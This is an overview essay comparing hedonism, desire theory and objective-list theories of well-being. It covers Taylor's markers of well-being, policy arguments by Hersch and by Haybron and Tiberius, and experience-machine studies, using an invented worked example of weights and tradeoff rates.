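# Theories of well-being: shared goods and disputed tradeoffs

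## Three theories of well-being and the goods they share

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is morally good or good for others. In everyday speech, the word mostly refers to health. The philosophical sense includes health, but also friendship, enjoyment and anything else that makes a life go well for the person living it. "Welfare", "self-interest" and "prudential value" mean much the same. The subject matters to anyone who tries to make people better off, and most of all to utilitarians, who hold that morality requires only maximizing total well-being.

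Theories of well-being concern only what is good for a person, which can differ from what is morally good. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Chris Heathwood imagines a student, Korva, who loves meat but has come to think that buying it from factory farms is wrong. In one future she keeps buying it and is content. In the other she gives up meat, enjoys her food less, sees less of the friends who tease her about it, and eats badly enough that her health suffers. Someone who grants that the vegetarian life is morally better can still see that the other life is better for Korva.

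In the book appendix *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) shaped the current debate by sorting theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theory and objective-list theory. Proponents of the three theories disagree about what ultimately makes a life go well, but most would wish a friend the same things: good health, good company, some understanding of the world and some fun.

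### Goods in themselves and goods as means

An intrinsic good is good for a person in itself, while an instrumental good is good for a person only because of what it leads to. Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* gives the examples of clean water, which makes people better off, and house fires, which make them worse off. Both have these effects by causing something else, and a theory of well-being has to identify what that is.

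We can test whether something is good in itself by imagining a person who gets it without its usual effects. Heathwood describes a lottery winner who immediately loses all the money in a foolish investment, and a person with no teeth who still sees the dentist twice a year. Neither has gained anything, so lottery wins and dental visits are good only as means.

The same test gives a less obvious result for health. Giles, another of Heathwood's characters, falls into a coma after an accident and dies two days later without waking. In one version of the case, the rest of his body is in perfect condition. In the other, one kidney works slightly less well. Heathwood is confident that the better kidney does Giles no good, so he removes health from the list of intrinsic goods. A defender of health might answer that a slight kidney defect over two days is too small for anyone to detect by intuition.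 Either way, health is worth having, since people need it for nearly everything else they enjoy, want or achieve.

### Hedonism, desire theory and the objective list

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasant experience is good for a person in itself, and only unpleasant experience bad. Hedonists ask how anything could benefit a person who doesn't enjoy it. Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, counts this thought among the reasons the view has long seemed obvious. Hedonists understand pleasure broadly, to include quenching a thirst, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, held that a pleasure's value depends mainly on its intensity and duration. The standard objection is that hedonists must rate a lifetime of pleasant illusion as highly as an equally pleasant real life. Robert Nozick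 pressed this objection with his imaginary "experience machine".

According to desire theory, well-being consists in getting what one wants or, in some versions, only what one would want if informed. Its proponents point out that people want more than experiences. Someone who wants to write a great novel, for example, would not get what she wants from a convincing hallucination of having written one. Economists had a different reason to adopt the theory, which is that choices are visible, whereas pleasure is inside people's heads and hard to measure. They therefore came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of the preferences that choices reveal.

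Here, "getting what one wants" means only that the wanted thing happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Parfit thought that counting every desire this way would include too much. He imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly wanting him to recover, and never learning that he did. The recovery hardly makes Parfit's own life go better, so he turned to a version that counts only desires about one's own life. This version still faces the standard objection that even a fully informed person may want something that seems to do them no good. John Rawls gives the example of a brilliant mathematician who prefers above all to count blades of grass.

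According to objective-list theory, several things, such as friendship, knowledge and pleasure, are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list included moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and awareness of true beauty. Guy Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposed achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Supporters of such theories think that people want things because those things are valuable. On their view, people want friends because friendship is worth having, and it would be odd to think that it became worth having when they started to want it. The standard objection is that the theory implies that people benefit from things they care nothing about.

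Heathwood supports that objection with the example of Ira, a happy and self-sufficient man who dutifully kept up friendships through his twenties, took no pleasure in them, wanted nothing from them, and let them lapse without regret. It does seem strange to insist that these friendships were good for him. Fletcher replies that every item on his list already involves some positive attitude. Friendship requires affection and achievement requires an aim, so a person who has these goods cannot be wholly indifferent. This reply defends his own list better than one that counts knowledge as a good regardless of the person's attitude. Hybrid theories go further, holding that a good benefits people only if they also enjoy or want it.

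Philosophers have criticized the threefold division itself. Samuel Clark, in *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being*, objects that it leaves out theories on which well-being is a person's well-founded satisfaction with their own life, and that "objective list" is a catch-all for whatever does not fit elsewhere. Fletcher sees no deep distinction between hedonism and the list theories, since hedonism is a list with one entry. These are fair points about classification, but they matter less when comparing how people with different theories would trade one good for another, because including life-satisfaction theorists would only add another set of tradeoffs to compare.

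### What is good and why it is good

Two people can agree on which things are good for a person and disagree about what makes them good. Fletcher calls a theory enumerative if it lists the goods and explanatory if it explains why they are good. He compares the Ten Commandments, which list wrongs, with the theory that acts are wrong because God forbids them. Crisp observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a hedonist and a desire theorist might both list pleasant experiences as good. The hedonist would say they are good because they are pleasant, while the desire theorist would say they are good because people want them.

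Parfit made the same point about deception. Most people want not to be deceived, and desire theorists and list theorists can agree that being deceived is bad for them. The desire theorist thinks deception is bad for people because they don't want it, while the list theorist thinks they don't want it because it is bad for them. Parfit thought the two theories would still be distinct even if they never disagreed about a case.

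There is wide agreement about which things are good for people. Heathwood cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who in *Enlightenment Now* takes it for granted that longevity, health, wealth, peace, safety, knowledge and happiness, among other things, contribute to human well-being. Heathwood sees no serious dispute that they do, but there is dispute about why.

The theories' disagreement about why something is good for a person makes little difference until that person has to give something up for it. Heathwood describes a student, Doualy, who works through a course on medieval Japanese history because she has read that knowledge is good for people. The subject never interests her and never proves useful. On hedonism or desire theory she has gained nothing, while a list theorist who counts knowledge as a good would say that she has gained a little. A hedonist would say that she would have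 done better to spend those hours watching films she liked, but a list theorist might disagree.

### Weights, tradeoff rates and a worked example

We can make the disagreement exact with an example in which four goods come in units: health, relationships, knowledge and entertainment. The weight of a good is how much one unit of it counts towards overall well-being. We score a life by multiplying the amount of each good by its weight and adding the results. For the hedonist below, the score is 3 × health + 4 × relationships + 1 × knowledge + 2 × entertainment.

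| | Hedonist | Desire theorist | List theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Relationships | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Entertainment | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| *Effect of giving up one unit of knowledge for one of entertainment* | +1 | 0 | −2 |

These numbers are invented. They have a rough rationale, since company gives most people more pleasure than study does and a list theorist considers knowledge valuable in itself, but no theory by itself implies such numbers.

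List theorists often say so. Fletcher makes no claim about the relative importance of his six goods. He notes that they might all count equally, or that some might be necessary for a good life no matter how much a person has of the others.

Desire theory comes closer to offering a method. What Parfit called its summative version assigns a positive number to each fulfilled desire and a negative number to each unfulfilled one, with larger numbers for stronger desires. The sum is the person's well-being. Because the numbers depend on each person's desires, a scholar and a footballer would need different columns in the table. Desire theorists also disagree about which desires to count. Parfit imagined that someone injects you with a drug that brings neither pleasure nor pain but makes you wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, and guarantees you a lifetime's supply. If every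 desire counts by its strength, the addiction makes your life better. Parfit found this incredible and preferred to count only desires about one's life, or a large part of it, taken as a whole, which implies that the addiction makes your life worse.

Hedonism provides a common unit, pleasure, but doesn't settle how much of it an hour of study or an evening with friends will yield. Hedonists agree that only pleasure is good in itself, but they disagree about how to compare pleasures. Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asks the reader to choose between eighty years of rich human life and the life of an oyster that feels some very faint pleasure for as long as one likes. By Bentham's reckoning, the oyster's life is better if it lasts long enough. John Stuart Mill, also a hedonist, held that some pleasures are of higher quality and that no amount of the lower kind makes up for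 them.

The table also simplifies by treating the value of a life as the sum of its parts. Clark calls such theories additive and contrasts them with "compositional" ones, on which the order or shape of a life also matters. For example, many people think a life of early failure and late success is better than one with the same successes and failures in reverse order, even though the sums are equal. Addition is still the simplest way to show how theories can agree on goods but disagree about choices.

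The bottom row shows that disagreement. When a person gives up one unit of knowledge for one of entertainment, the hedonist sees a gain of 1 (−1 + 2), the desire theorist sees no change (−2 + 2), and the list theorist sees a loss of 2 (−3 + 1). A tradeoff rate is how much of one good makes up for the loss of one unit of another. The rate for a lost unit of knowledge is half a unit of entertainment for the hedonist, one unit for the desire theorist, and three for the list theorist. With additive scores, the rate is the weight of the lost good divided by the weight of its replacement.

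Only these ratios affect what each theorist would choose. Doubling every weight in the list theorist's column would turn the −2 into −4 without changing any of that theorist's rankings. So adding +1, 0 and −2 does not show that the swap is bad on balance. The sum would be meaningful only if a point were worth the same in every column, and nothing in the three theories establishes that.

One option dominates another if it has at least as much of every good and more of at least one. If a person can gain a unit of knowledge and lose nothing, the hedonist, the desire theorist and the list theorist all approve, and they would approve whatever positive weights they gave the goods. The three can also agree when neither option dominates. Giving up a unit of entertainment for a unit of relationships scores +2, +1 and +2, so all three count it as an improvement, but this agreement depends on the particular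 weights.

No option dominates another on the frontier, the set of feasible options in which no good can be increased without reducing another. Suppose someone has ten free evenings and can spend each at a lecture, worth one unit of knowledge, or a film, worth one unit of entertainment. Leaving three evenings empty is off the frontier, and all three theorists would tell the person to fill them. Once all ten are full, another film means one fewer lecture. The hedonist scores ten films at 20 and ten lectures at 10, the list theorist scores them at 10 and 30, and the desire theorist scores every division of the ten evenings at 20. Fixed weights exaggerate the contrast, since a tenth film in a row is seldom as good as the first, but the direction of the disagreement does not depend on them.

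All three theorists listed the same four goods from the start. It is unclear how much this agreement settles if they disagree about how much of one good is worth giving up for another.

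## The case that the theories agree in practice

Some philosophers think the choice among theories of well-being makes little difference outside philosophy. Utilitarians who hold this view expect to give much the same practical advice whether hedonism, desire theory or objective-list theory turns out to be true. They can point out that the theories give similar lists of goods, and can explain why.

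The theories tend to agree because the things they value are causally linked. People tend to want the things that list theorists consider worth having, such as friends and interesting work, and they tend to be happier when they get what they want. They also come to want more of what they enjoyed and less of what disappointed them. Someone who makes a close friend therefore usually gains on all three theories, because she has a friend, has something she wanted, and enjoys the company. Each theorist can use these links to support their own view. A hedonist, for example, can say that friendship seems good in itself only because it so regularly brings pleasure.

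If the overlap has causes, it could end when they change, for example through technology that lets people alter minds directly. Suppose parents could engineer descendants who feel bliss while doing nothing. A hedonist would have to call this a great benefit to the descendants, while most list theorists would say it deprived them of most of what makes a life good. Virtual reality and digital minds might separate the goods in similar ways. The case for agreement is therefore strongest for people much like those alive now, living in familiar conditions.

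### Taylor's markers

Tim Taylor, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, developed this case to help governments measure national well-being. Taylor (2015) argues in *The markers of wellbeing* that if a government adopts one theory and measures what it counts as good, everyone who rejects the theory will object. If the government instead collects a mixture of measures, as Britain's statistics office did with 41 of them, it has no principled reason for choosing those measures over others. Taylor wanted to justify using such a mixture.

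Taylor points out that something can be relevant to measuring well-being in three ways. It can be constitutive (part of what well-being is), productive (tending to cause well-being) or indicative (going along with well-being without being part of it or causing it). Frequent smiling might be indicative, though he warns that a government would do no good by making people smile. He calls something a marker of well-being if, on every mainstream theory, it is constitutive, reliably productive or reliably indicative of an individual's well-being, so proponents of different theories can accept the same marker for different reasons.

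Taylor uses "mainstream" to mean well established and widely held, and he thinks five kinds of theory qualify: hedonism, desire theory, objective-list theory, life-satisfaction theory, and the neo-Aristotelian view that well-being consists in developing and exercising human capacities. He calls a marker reliable if it produces or indicates well-being most of the time and in a variety of contexts. He sets no numerical threshold because he sees no meaningful way to set one. He leaves out gross domestic product because living in a country with a large economy does little directly for any particular person. He also allows that someone can have plenty of one marker and still be badly off, like a person with close relationships who is in constant pain.

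Taylor built his list of markers in rounds. He first judged each candidate by how strong a case it had under every theory, preferring those that more theorists regard as constitutive of well-being, and by how well it fitted ordinary opinion. Happiness, in the sense of feeling good, and health were the most secure. In the next round, he also looked for evidence that other candidates correlated with markers already on the list, and added four more. In the last round, he relied more on such correlations and less on ordinary opinion, and added leisure, adequate income and rewarding employment.

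| Marker | Who regards it as constitutive | Why others accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Hedonists; some list theorists and Aristotelians | People want it, and people with other goods tend to be happier |
| Health | Many list theorists and Aristotelians | Illness causes distress and gets in the way of people's goals |
| Life satisfaction | Life-satisfaction theorists | It is a person's own judgement of how life is going |
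| Success in central goals | Desire theorists; some list theorists | Reaching a goal tends to make people happier |
| Supportive relationships | Some list theorists and Aristotelians | They bring happiness, and friends help people get what they want |
| Personal development | Aristotelians; some list theorists | Skills help people get what they want |
| Leisure | Some list theorists | People want it and enjoy it |
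| Adequate income | No mainstream theorist | It pays for health and the pursuit of goals |
| Rewarding employment | No mainstream theorist | It brings income and often company or satisfaction |

Theorists who disagree about what well-being is can still accept health as a marker of it. Many list theorists include health on their lists, and Aristotelians tend to see it as part of human flourishing or a condition for it. Desire theorists can accept it because people want to be healthy and because illness frustrates their other desires. Hedonists can point out that pain and distress are major sources of unhappiness, and that studies find healthier people to be happier on average. Taylor grants that some people adapt to illness or disability and live very well, but a marker only has to be generally reliable. So someone can agree with Heathwood that a slightly better kidney did the comatose Giles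 no good and still accept health as a marker.

Hedonists need no further argument that happiness is good for people. A desire theorist can say that people want to be happy, and that happiness is a sign of fulfilled desires because people are usually happier when they get what they want. This sign can be misleading, since someone may be happy because she falsely believes she got what she wanted. A list theorist who leaves happiness off the list can still expect people with friends, knowledge and achievements to be happier than people without them. People also get used to bad circumstances, so a person's happiness may suggest that her life is going better than it is. Taylor replies that this calls for caution in measuring happiness but does not show that being happy does a person no good.

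The argument convincingly shows that the theories can agree on whether a change is for the better. If a policy makes people healthier and changes nothing else, proponents of all five theories have reason to welcome it. But some of the agreement follows from Taylor's definitions. Taylor defines a supportive relationship as one from which the person benefits, and an adequate income as one large enough to secure other markers. Few people could deny that such things are good for a person, though they might still disagree about whether a particular marriage or salary qualifies.

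The causal claims behind the list are also less secure than they look. Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues (2024), in *Wellbeing public policy needs more theory*, complain that researchers have found many correlates of well-being without learning how they work. For example, studies link education to a sense of meaning in life, but they usually measure education by formal qualifications. The basketball player LeBron James went straight from school to the professional game and said that winning a championship was all that mattered to him. A degree might have delayed what gave his life meaning. Married people tend to be more satisfied with life, but people who rate their marriages as poor are much less satisfied than single people. If most of the benefit comes from friendship between spouses, a government that promotes marriage as such may achieve little. A hedonist who values education only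 for its effects cannot judge its worth without knowing those effects.

Taylor assigns no weights to his nine markers. He concedes that measuring well-being by a single theory would probably give a more detailed picture and a clearer account of how its elements relate, and would separate what well-being consists in from what merely causes or accompanies it. He considers the loss of detail slight and worth accepting for wider agreement. The loss may well be slight for a government that only wants to know whether health, leisure and income are each rising or falling, but it is more serious for one deciding how much leisure people should give up for a higher income.

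His own remarks suggest that the theorists would weigh markers of well-being differently. He says that success in central goals fits hedonism less well than it fits desire theory, because a person may struggle unhappily for years to reach a goal. Both theorists can accept such success as a marker, but the desire theorist has more reason to give up pleasure for it.

### Narrowing the question to policy

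Gil Hersch, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, argues in *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy* that governments can ignore many of the cases that divide philosophers.

One reason is that liberal governments leave much of life alone. Hersch imagines a woman who wants to buy her spouse the perfect birthday present, but the search causes her severe anxiety. Buying the present is good for her according to desire theory, but may be bad for her according to hedonism. Officials need not settle this, because governments should not have policies on birthday presents. Officials also deal with groups. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished a rich person who fasts by choice from a poor person who starves, and theorists may disagree about how badly off the person who fasts is. But nearly everyone who suffers from malnutrition is starving rather than fasting, so policy-makers can set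 the distinction aside. Hersch adds that measures of well-being have large errors for individuals, but that these tend to cancel out in a large group. Finally, officials need not worry about experience machines or people who count blades of grass, because they do not face such cases.

Hersch's argument about the thought experiments is strong. Philosophers invent them to separate goods that usually occur together, so a theory can fail in one of them and still be a sound guide to decisions about hospitals. The argument about groups is weaker. Averaging removes random errors, but not a consistent difference in how theories weigh goods. If a list theorist values a year of study more than a hedonist does for nearly every student, averaging over a million students does not reduce their disagreement.

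It is also unclear how much the limits on government support the case for agreement. They reduce the number of disputes, but those that remain could affect a large share of the decisions governments do make. Hersch himself notes that if most people have no wish to spend time outdoors, a desire theorist might think national parks a waste of money, while a list theorist might think them a prudent investment. He claims only that the theories disagree less about policy than in philosophy, and says that how much they overlap depends on the details of the theories and on the policies under consideration.

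### Asking people what they value

In *Well-Being Policy*, the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius (2015) defend "pragmatic subjectivism", the view that a government should consult its citizens' values and promote what they see as good for them. That means pleasure for a citizen who is a hedonist and excellence for an Aristotelian. Haybron and Tiberius argue that respect for persons forbids a government from assuming any theory of well-being, including a subjective one. Their view is subjective only as a guide to policy, so they can accept that citizens are sometimes wrong about what is good for them.

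Haybron and Tiberius restrict the view to "personal welfare values", the values that people see as bearing on their own well-being, rather than counting every preference. An earlier version, *Normative Foundations for Well-Being Policy* (2012), concludes that there is no single correct way to find out what people value, and that the answer will often be somewhat indeterminate. They still recommend that governments include happiness and life satisfaction among their main measures, because people value these widely and deeply.

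According to Hersch, Haybron and Tiberius also think that all the major theories agree in practice about which things matter most for most people, and that most people value those things too. Their examples include health, enjoyment and freedom from suffering. This claim is bolder than Taylor's because it requires some agreement about which goods matter most, while Taylor needs agreement only that each marker is good.

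### Hersch's objection

In *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, Hersch himself denies that a government can do without theories altogether. He argues that nobody has produced an account that covers well-being as a whole, gives useful guidance and relies on no theory of what well-being is.

Hersch objects that pragmatic subjectivism adds nothing where the theories agree, since a government could then follow any one of them and reach the same verdict. Where they disagree, the government would have to rely on citizens' own values, so it would need to know when those values are mistaken and which of them concern the citizen's own welfare rather than other people's. Hersch does not see how it could know either without some theory of well-being.

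The charge that a neutral list is redundant seems too strong. A government cannot know where the theories agree until someone has compared them, as Taylor tried to do. A neutral list may also help justify a policy that every theory already supports, because it gives citizens a reason to accept the policy whatever theory they hold. A Catholic who rejects hedonism has little reason to accept a health service justified by hedonism, even if she would have supported the same service on other grounds.

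Hersch's complaint about conflicting measures is harder to answer. He directs it at two other philosophers, Daniel Hausman and Sam Wren-Lewis. Hausman treats people's choices as evidence of what is good for them when they know their options, judge well and are pursuing their own good. Wren-Lewis relies on psychological measures such as reported happiness. Hersch points out that there can be equally good grounds for trusting two measures that favour different policies. In a well-known study, for instance, colonoscopy patients' reports of pain during the procedure differed from their memories of it. Without a theory of well-being, he argues, a government has no basis for choosing between such measures.

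Hersch mentions Taylor's list among the attempts to do without theory, but he does not criticize it in the same detail and borrows the idea of a marker for his own account. The complaint applies to Taylor's list too, because a reform that raises people's incomes but leaves them with less leisure improves one of Taylor's markers and worsens another.

Such conflicts matter most near the top of a government. A health minister may be able to work with a measure of health, and an education minister with a measure of education. But a prime minister who divides money between the two departments and cares about people's well-being has to compare how much spending on each would improve it.

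Suppose a sum of money would buy either clinics that provide 10 units of health or schools that provide 15 units of knowledge. In the earlier example, the hedonist, the desire theorist and the list theorist all gave health a weight of 3, but gave knowledge weights of 1, 2 and 3 respectively. All three therefore score the clinics at 30, but the hedonist scores the schools at 15, the desire theorist at 30 and the list theorist at 45. Their agreement that health and knowledge are both good for people does not help them choose between the clinics and the schools.

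The three theories would agree if one option offered much more than the other. If the schools provided fewer than 10 units of knowledge, all three would choose the clinics. If they provided more than 30, all three would choose the schools. Between 10 and 30, at least two of the theories would rank the options differently. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever people agree that two goods are valuable but give them different relative weights.

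Taylor's argument supports agreement about signs, meaning whether more of something is better or worse for a person. The theories plausibly agree about rough priorities too. Proponents of all of them can accept that relieving severe pain is worth more than a slightly longer lunch break, because the difference is large enough to hold under any plausible weights. But Taylor, Haybron and Tiberius, and Hersch do not show that these proponents would agree about tradeoff rates. A defender of convergence could reply that schools also lead to better jobs, better health and more friends, so a real hedonist would value them much more than a low weight for knowledge suggests. That would bring the three closer together, but how much closer depends on causal facts that Fabian and colleagues say are poorly understood.

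### Better evidence or a compromise

In *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being*, Fumagalli (2022) doubts that more data alone could resolve the differences between measures of well-being. He expects better instruments to remove some of these differences, and others to persist because researchers disagree about what they are trying to measure. His example is the "U-index", which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger proposed as a guide to policy. It records the share of time that people spend in an unpleasant state. Researchers could measure that share perfectly and still not know how well people's lives were going, since few people think of their own well-being as just the balance of pleasant over unpleasant states.

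Fumagalli therefore considers philosophical theories indispensable. He would combine two approaches. In the first, philosophers supply the theory and scientists develop measures to fit it. In the second, called coherentism, theory and evidence are each revised in light of the other. He argues that the combination can meet the main objections to relying on theory, including that philosophers have never agreed on one. But he presses coherentists to say how they would settle conflicts between theories and findings, and anyone choosing between clinics and schools faces a similar question about the weights.

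Hersch proposes a compromise among the theories, which he compares to three friends choosing a sport to watch. Amy likes basketball because it has a ball, Ben likes tennis because the players do not touch, and Casey likes relay racing because it is a team sport. They can all enjoy volleyball. Hersch tries to find a similar overlap for well-being by reducing each family of theories to its central commitment. He takes the requirement that only experiences count from hedonism and similar views, and the requirement that the person must endorse what happens from desire theory. He found list theories harder to reduce. Requiring that something be objectively good would be circular, and requiring that it be a form of human excellence would exclude several important list theories, so he settled for the requirement that the thing must really occur.

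Hersch combines these requirements and says that, for policy purposes, well-being consists of endorsed veridical experiences. An evening with a real friend whose company one wants and enjoys would count, but a pleasant illusion would not, because it is not veridical. Nor would the recovery of Parfit's stranger count for Parfit, who never learned of it, or Ira's dutiful friendships for Ira, who did not want them. Hersch accepts that a researcher whose work leads to a cure gains nothing from this if she never finds out.

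Hersch presents this as a useful basis for policy, not as the truth about well-being. It still isn't neutral between the theories. A hedonist who accepts it must ignore pleasures that rest on false beliefs, though hedonism counts these as no worse than any others. A list theorist must ignore knowledge that people acquire without caring about it. Hersch thinks both could accept this, and in most policy decisions they probably could.

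The compromise helps less with comparisons. A lecture and an evening with friends can both be endorsed veridical experiences, and the account gives no rate for trading one against the other. Hersch knows of no existing measure that best captures the account. He suspects the most promising one would be an index with a component for each requirement, and whoever built it would have to decide how much each component should count.

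## What changes when a good is valued only as a means

Anyone who builds an index of well-being has to decide how much weight to give friendship. A hedonist would ask how much pleasure friends bring, while a list theorist would also ask how much friendship is worth in itself. Even if they chose the same weight, the hedonist would have to revise it if friends began to bring more or less pleasure.

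A means is worth the difference it makes to its end. Suppose an evening with a friend brings 4 units of pleasure and an evening alone brings none. For the hedonist, the friend's company is worth 4 − 0 = 4. It can lose that value in three ways:

- The causal link breaks. The friends start to quarrel, the evening brings no pleasure, and the difference is 0 − 0.
- A cheaper means appears. A television series brings the same 4 units with less trouble, so the difference is 4 − 4.
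- The end is already secured. The person is so content that evening that company would add nothing.

Suppose a list theorist counts each unit of pleasure as 1 and adds 2 for the friendship itself. In all three cases, the friend no longer adds to her pleasure, but the friendship itself still counts for 2. She would therefore give up as much as 2 units of pleasure to keep it, while the hedonist would give up none.

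The friend is as good company as ever after the television series appears, but the hedonist now loses less by doing without him. If the series ended, the friend's company would be worth 4 again.

Taylor also argues that if health is part of well-being, being healthy always makes a person better off than she would otherwise have been, whereas something that only produces well-being can fail to do so. He cites studies in which religion tends to make people better off, but points out that membership of some cults has done the opposite. He advises finding out why a factor usually helps and looking out for cases where that reason is missing. A means can also matter less as the end it serves becomes secure. Taylor reports that income correlates well with happiness among people who have little, but less well among people who have more.

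### Friendship, health and knowledge

A desire theorist has to ask what the person wants for its own sake. If a man wants a tennis partner only so that he can play, a new partner or a good ball machine would serve him equally well. A woman who wants her old friend's company, and not just the fun they have, would not get what she wants from a replacement. For her, friendship keeps its value in all three cases, much as it does for the list theorist. But it would lose that value if she stopped wanting it. On desire theory, Ira lost nothing when he let his friendships lapse without regret.

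Health is a more mixed case. Taylor notes that some mental illness is bad in itself even for a hedonist, because part of having depression is feeling bad. But if a painkiller with no side effects removed all the pain from a worn knee, the hedonist would care about the joint only because of the walks and games it still ruled out. The desire theorist would ask whether the patient wanted to run again or only wanted the pain to stop. A list theorist who includes health would say the patient was still missing something. Heathwood's example of the comatose Giles suggests that many people would side with the hedonist here.

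Knowledge valued only as a means can lose its value in three ways. Someone may be learning Portuguese in order to work in Lisbon. While she needs the language for the job, hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists might all give her the same advice. But the job may fall through, an earpiece may start to translate perfectly, or she may finish the posting and come home. In each case, the hedonist sees no reason for her to continue the lessons unless she enjoys them or expects to enjoy what they lead to. The desire theorist agrees unless the learner wants to know the language for its own sake. A list theorist who counts knowledge as a good (Fletcher does not) thinks she would still gain something from another year of study.

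### When pleasure is only a sign

Desire theorists can treat pleasure as merely a sign of fulfilled desire. A climber who wants to reach a summit will probably be elated when she gets there. The hedonist thinks the climb was good for her because of the elation, while the desire theorist thinks it was good for her because she reached the summit, and takes the elation as evidence that she got what she wanted. If a drug gave her the same elation at base camp, the hedonist would consider it an easier way to get the same benefit. The desire theorist would say the drug did nothing for her except satisfy any desire she had to feel elated.

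Crisp observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that some philosophers define pleasure as an experience one wants to continue. On that definition every pleasure satisfies a desire, so hedonism and desire theory become hard to tell apart. They still differ over the climber, who wanted the summit as well as the feeling.

Taylor's example of smiling shows what can happen when someone targets a sign of well-being. If people who smile more score higher on measures of well-being, a government could reasonably count smiles to see how people were doing. But if it gave people a medicine that acted on the facial nerves and made them smile involuntarily, the count would stop being informative, because smiles are a sign of well-being only when people smile for the usual reasons. Engineers face the same problem when they train a machine-learning system to optimize a proxy.

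A desire theorist could say much the same about a drug that causes elation. If a government used such a drug to raise reported happiness, she might think it had raised the measure of well-being without making people better off. A hedonist would reply that it had improved people's lives, provided that they really felt better.

### The experience machine

Nozick's experience machine is the extreme case of an easier means. In his 1974 version, neuropsychologists stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while her body floats in a tank. She chooses her experiences in advance, two years at a time. In his 1989 version, the choice is for life, friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines, and everyone else may use one too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. The user forgets having plugged in.

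Nozick's experience machine provides all the pleasure of friendship, health and knowledge without providing any of them. A hedonist who expects more pleasure inside the machine than outside must therefore say that plugging in would be better for her. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not only to have the experience.

Desire theory seems to avoid the problem, since a person who wants to write a novel does not write one in the tank. But Bramble's *The Experience Machine* (2016) questions the usual view that the machine poses no difficulty for desire theorists. Lorenzo Buscicchi's Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, also titled *The Experience Machine*, raises the difficulty that some people do want to plug in. Desire theory implies that they would be better off inside, and anyone who thinks the machine would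 be bad for everybody has to reject that implication too.

*Lopsided Lives* (Pummer 2017) describes Crisp's later, improved version of the example. Life A contains a lot of pleasure along with friendship, love, knowledge and satisfied desires. Life B feels exactly the same, but a supercomputer simulates all of it. The two lives contain equal amounts of pleasure and pain, so hedonism implies that they are equally good for the people who live them, but most people find A better.

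Nozick asks people to give up reality for more pleasure, so someone who thinks reality has some value could still accept if the extra pleasure were great enough. Crisp holds pleasure fixed, which tests whether reality has any value at all. Shelly Kagan had made a similar comparison without any technology, using a businessman who is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they are all deceiving him for their own gain. If nothing ever spoils his happiness, a hedonist must say that his life is as good for him as it would be if the love and respect were real.

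Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, suspect that moral judgement affects people's reactions to Crisp's case. Life A does some good in the world and life B does none, so readers may admire A more and conclude that it is better for the person living it. This worry is reasonable for a life that includes scientific discoveries, but less so for the businessman, whose colleagues could gain as much from his work whether or not they respected him.

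### What people choose

Nozick assumed that nearly everyone would refuse to plug into the experience machine, and for decades philosophers accepted this without testing it. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine and could leave. He told one group nothing about their lives outside, a second that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really rich artists in Monaco.

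Dan Weijers tried to remove other distractions as well. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports a study in which first-year philosophy and marketing students each received one of seven versions of the scenario. In the most refined version, a stranger named Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. The students had to say which life would be best for him from now on.

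In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) kept Boris but made the two lives equally happy, and recruited participants online. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of conference slides, Weijers (2018) describes two online surveys about a machine that serves only one person. In one survey, all the participant's family and friends had already moved into their own machines.

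| Study | Choice | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2013) | Enter Nozick's machine | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Leave the machine, life outside unknown | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Leave the machine for prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Leave the machine for wealth in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers (2013) | Boris, with much more pleasure in the machine | 77 | 45% |
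| Rowland | Boris, with equal happiness | 81 | 90% |
| Weijers (2018) | Enter a one-person machine | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers (2018) | The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 | 32% |

De Brigard attributed his results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. If people stay in reality when they think they are in it, and many stay in the machine when they think they are in that, then refusing Nozick's offer may have little to do with valuing reality. A more recent chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), adds risk aversion as an explanation and points to the meaning people find in virtual worlds such as Second Life. However, the other people in Second Life are real, which weakens the comparison with the machine.

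De Brigard's experiment was small. With 24 students in a group, one student changes the result by about four percentage points. Leaving the machine would also have meant losing everyone they knew, so some may have chosen to stay for the sake of those relationships. Still, the general finding has support beyond one class of undergraduates. When De Brigard told students that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, 59% chose to stay in the machine. Basil Smith put a similar case to a more varied sample in two countries, and 71% chose to stay.

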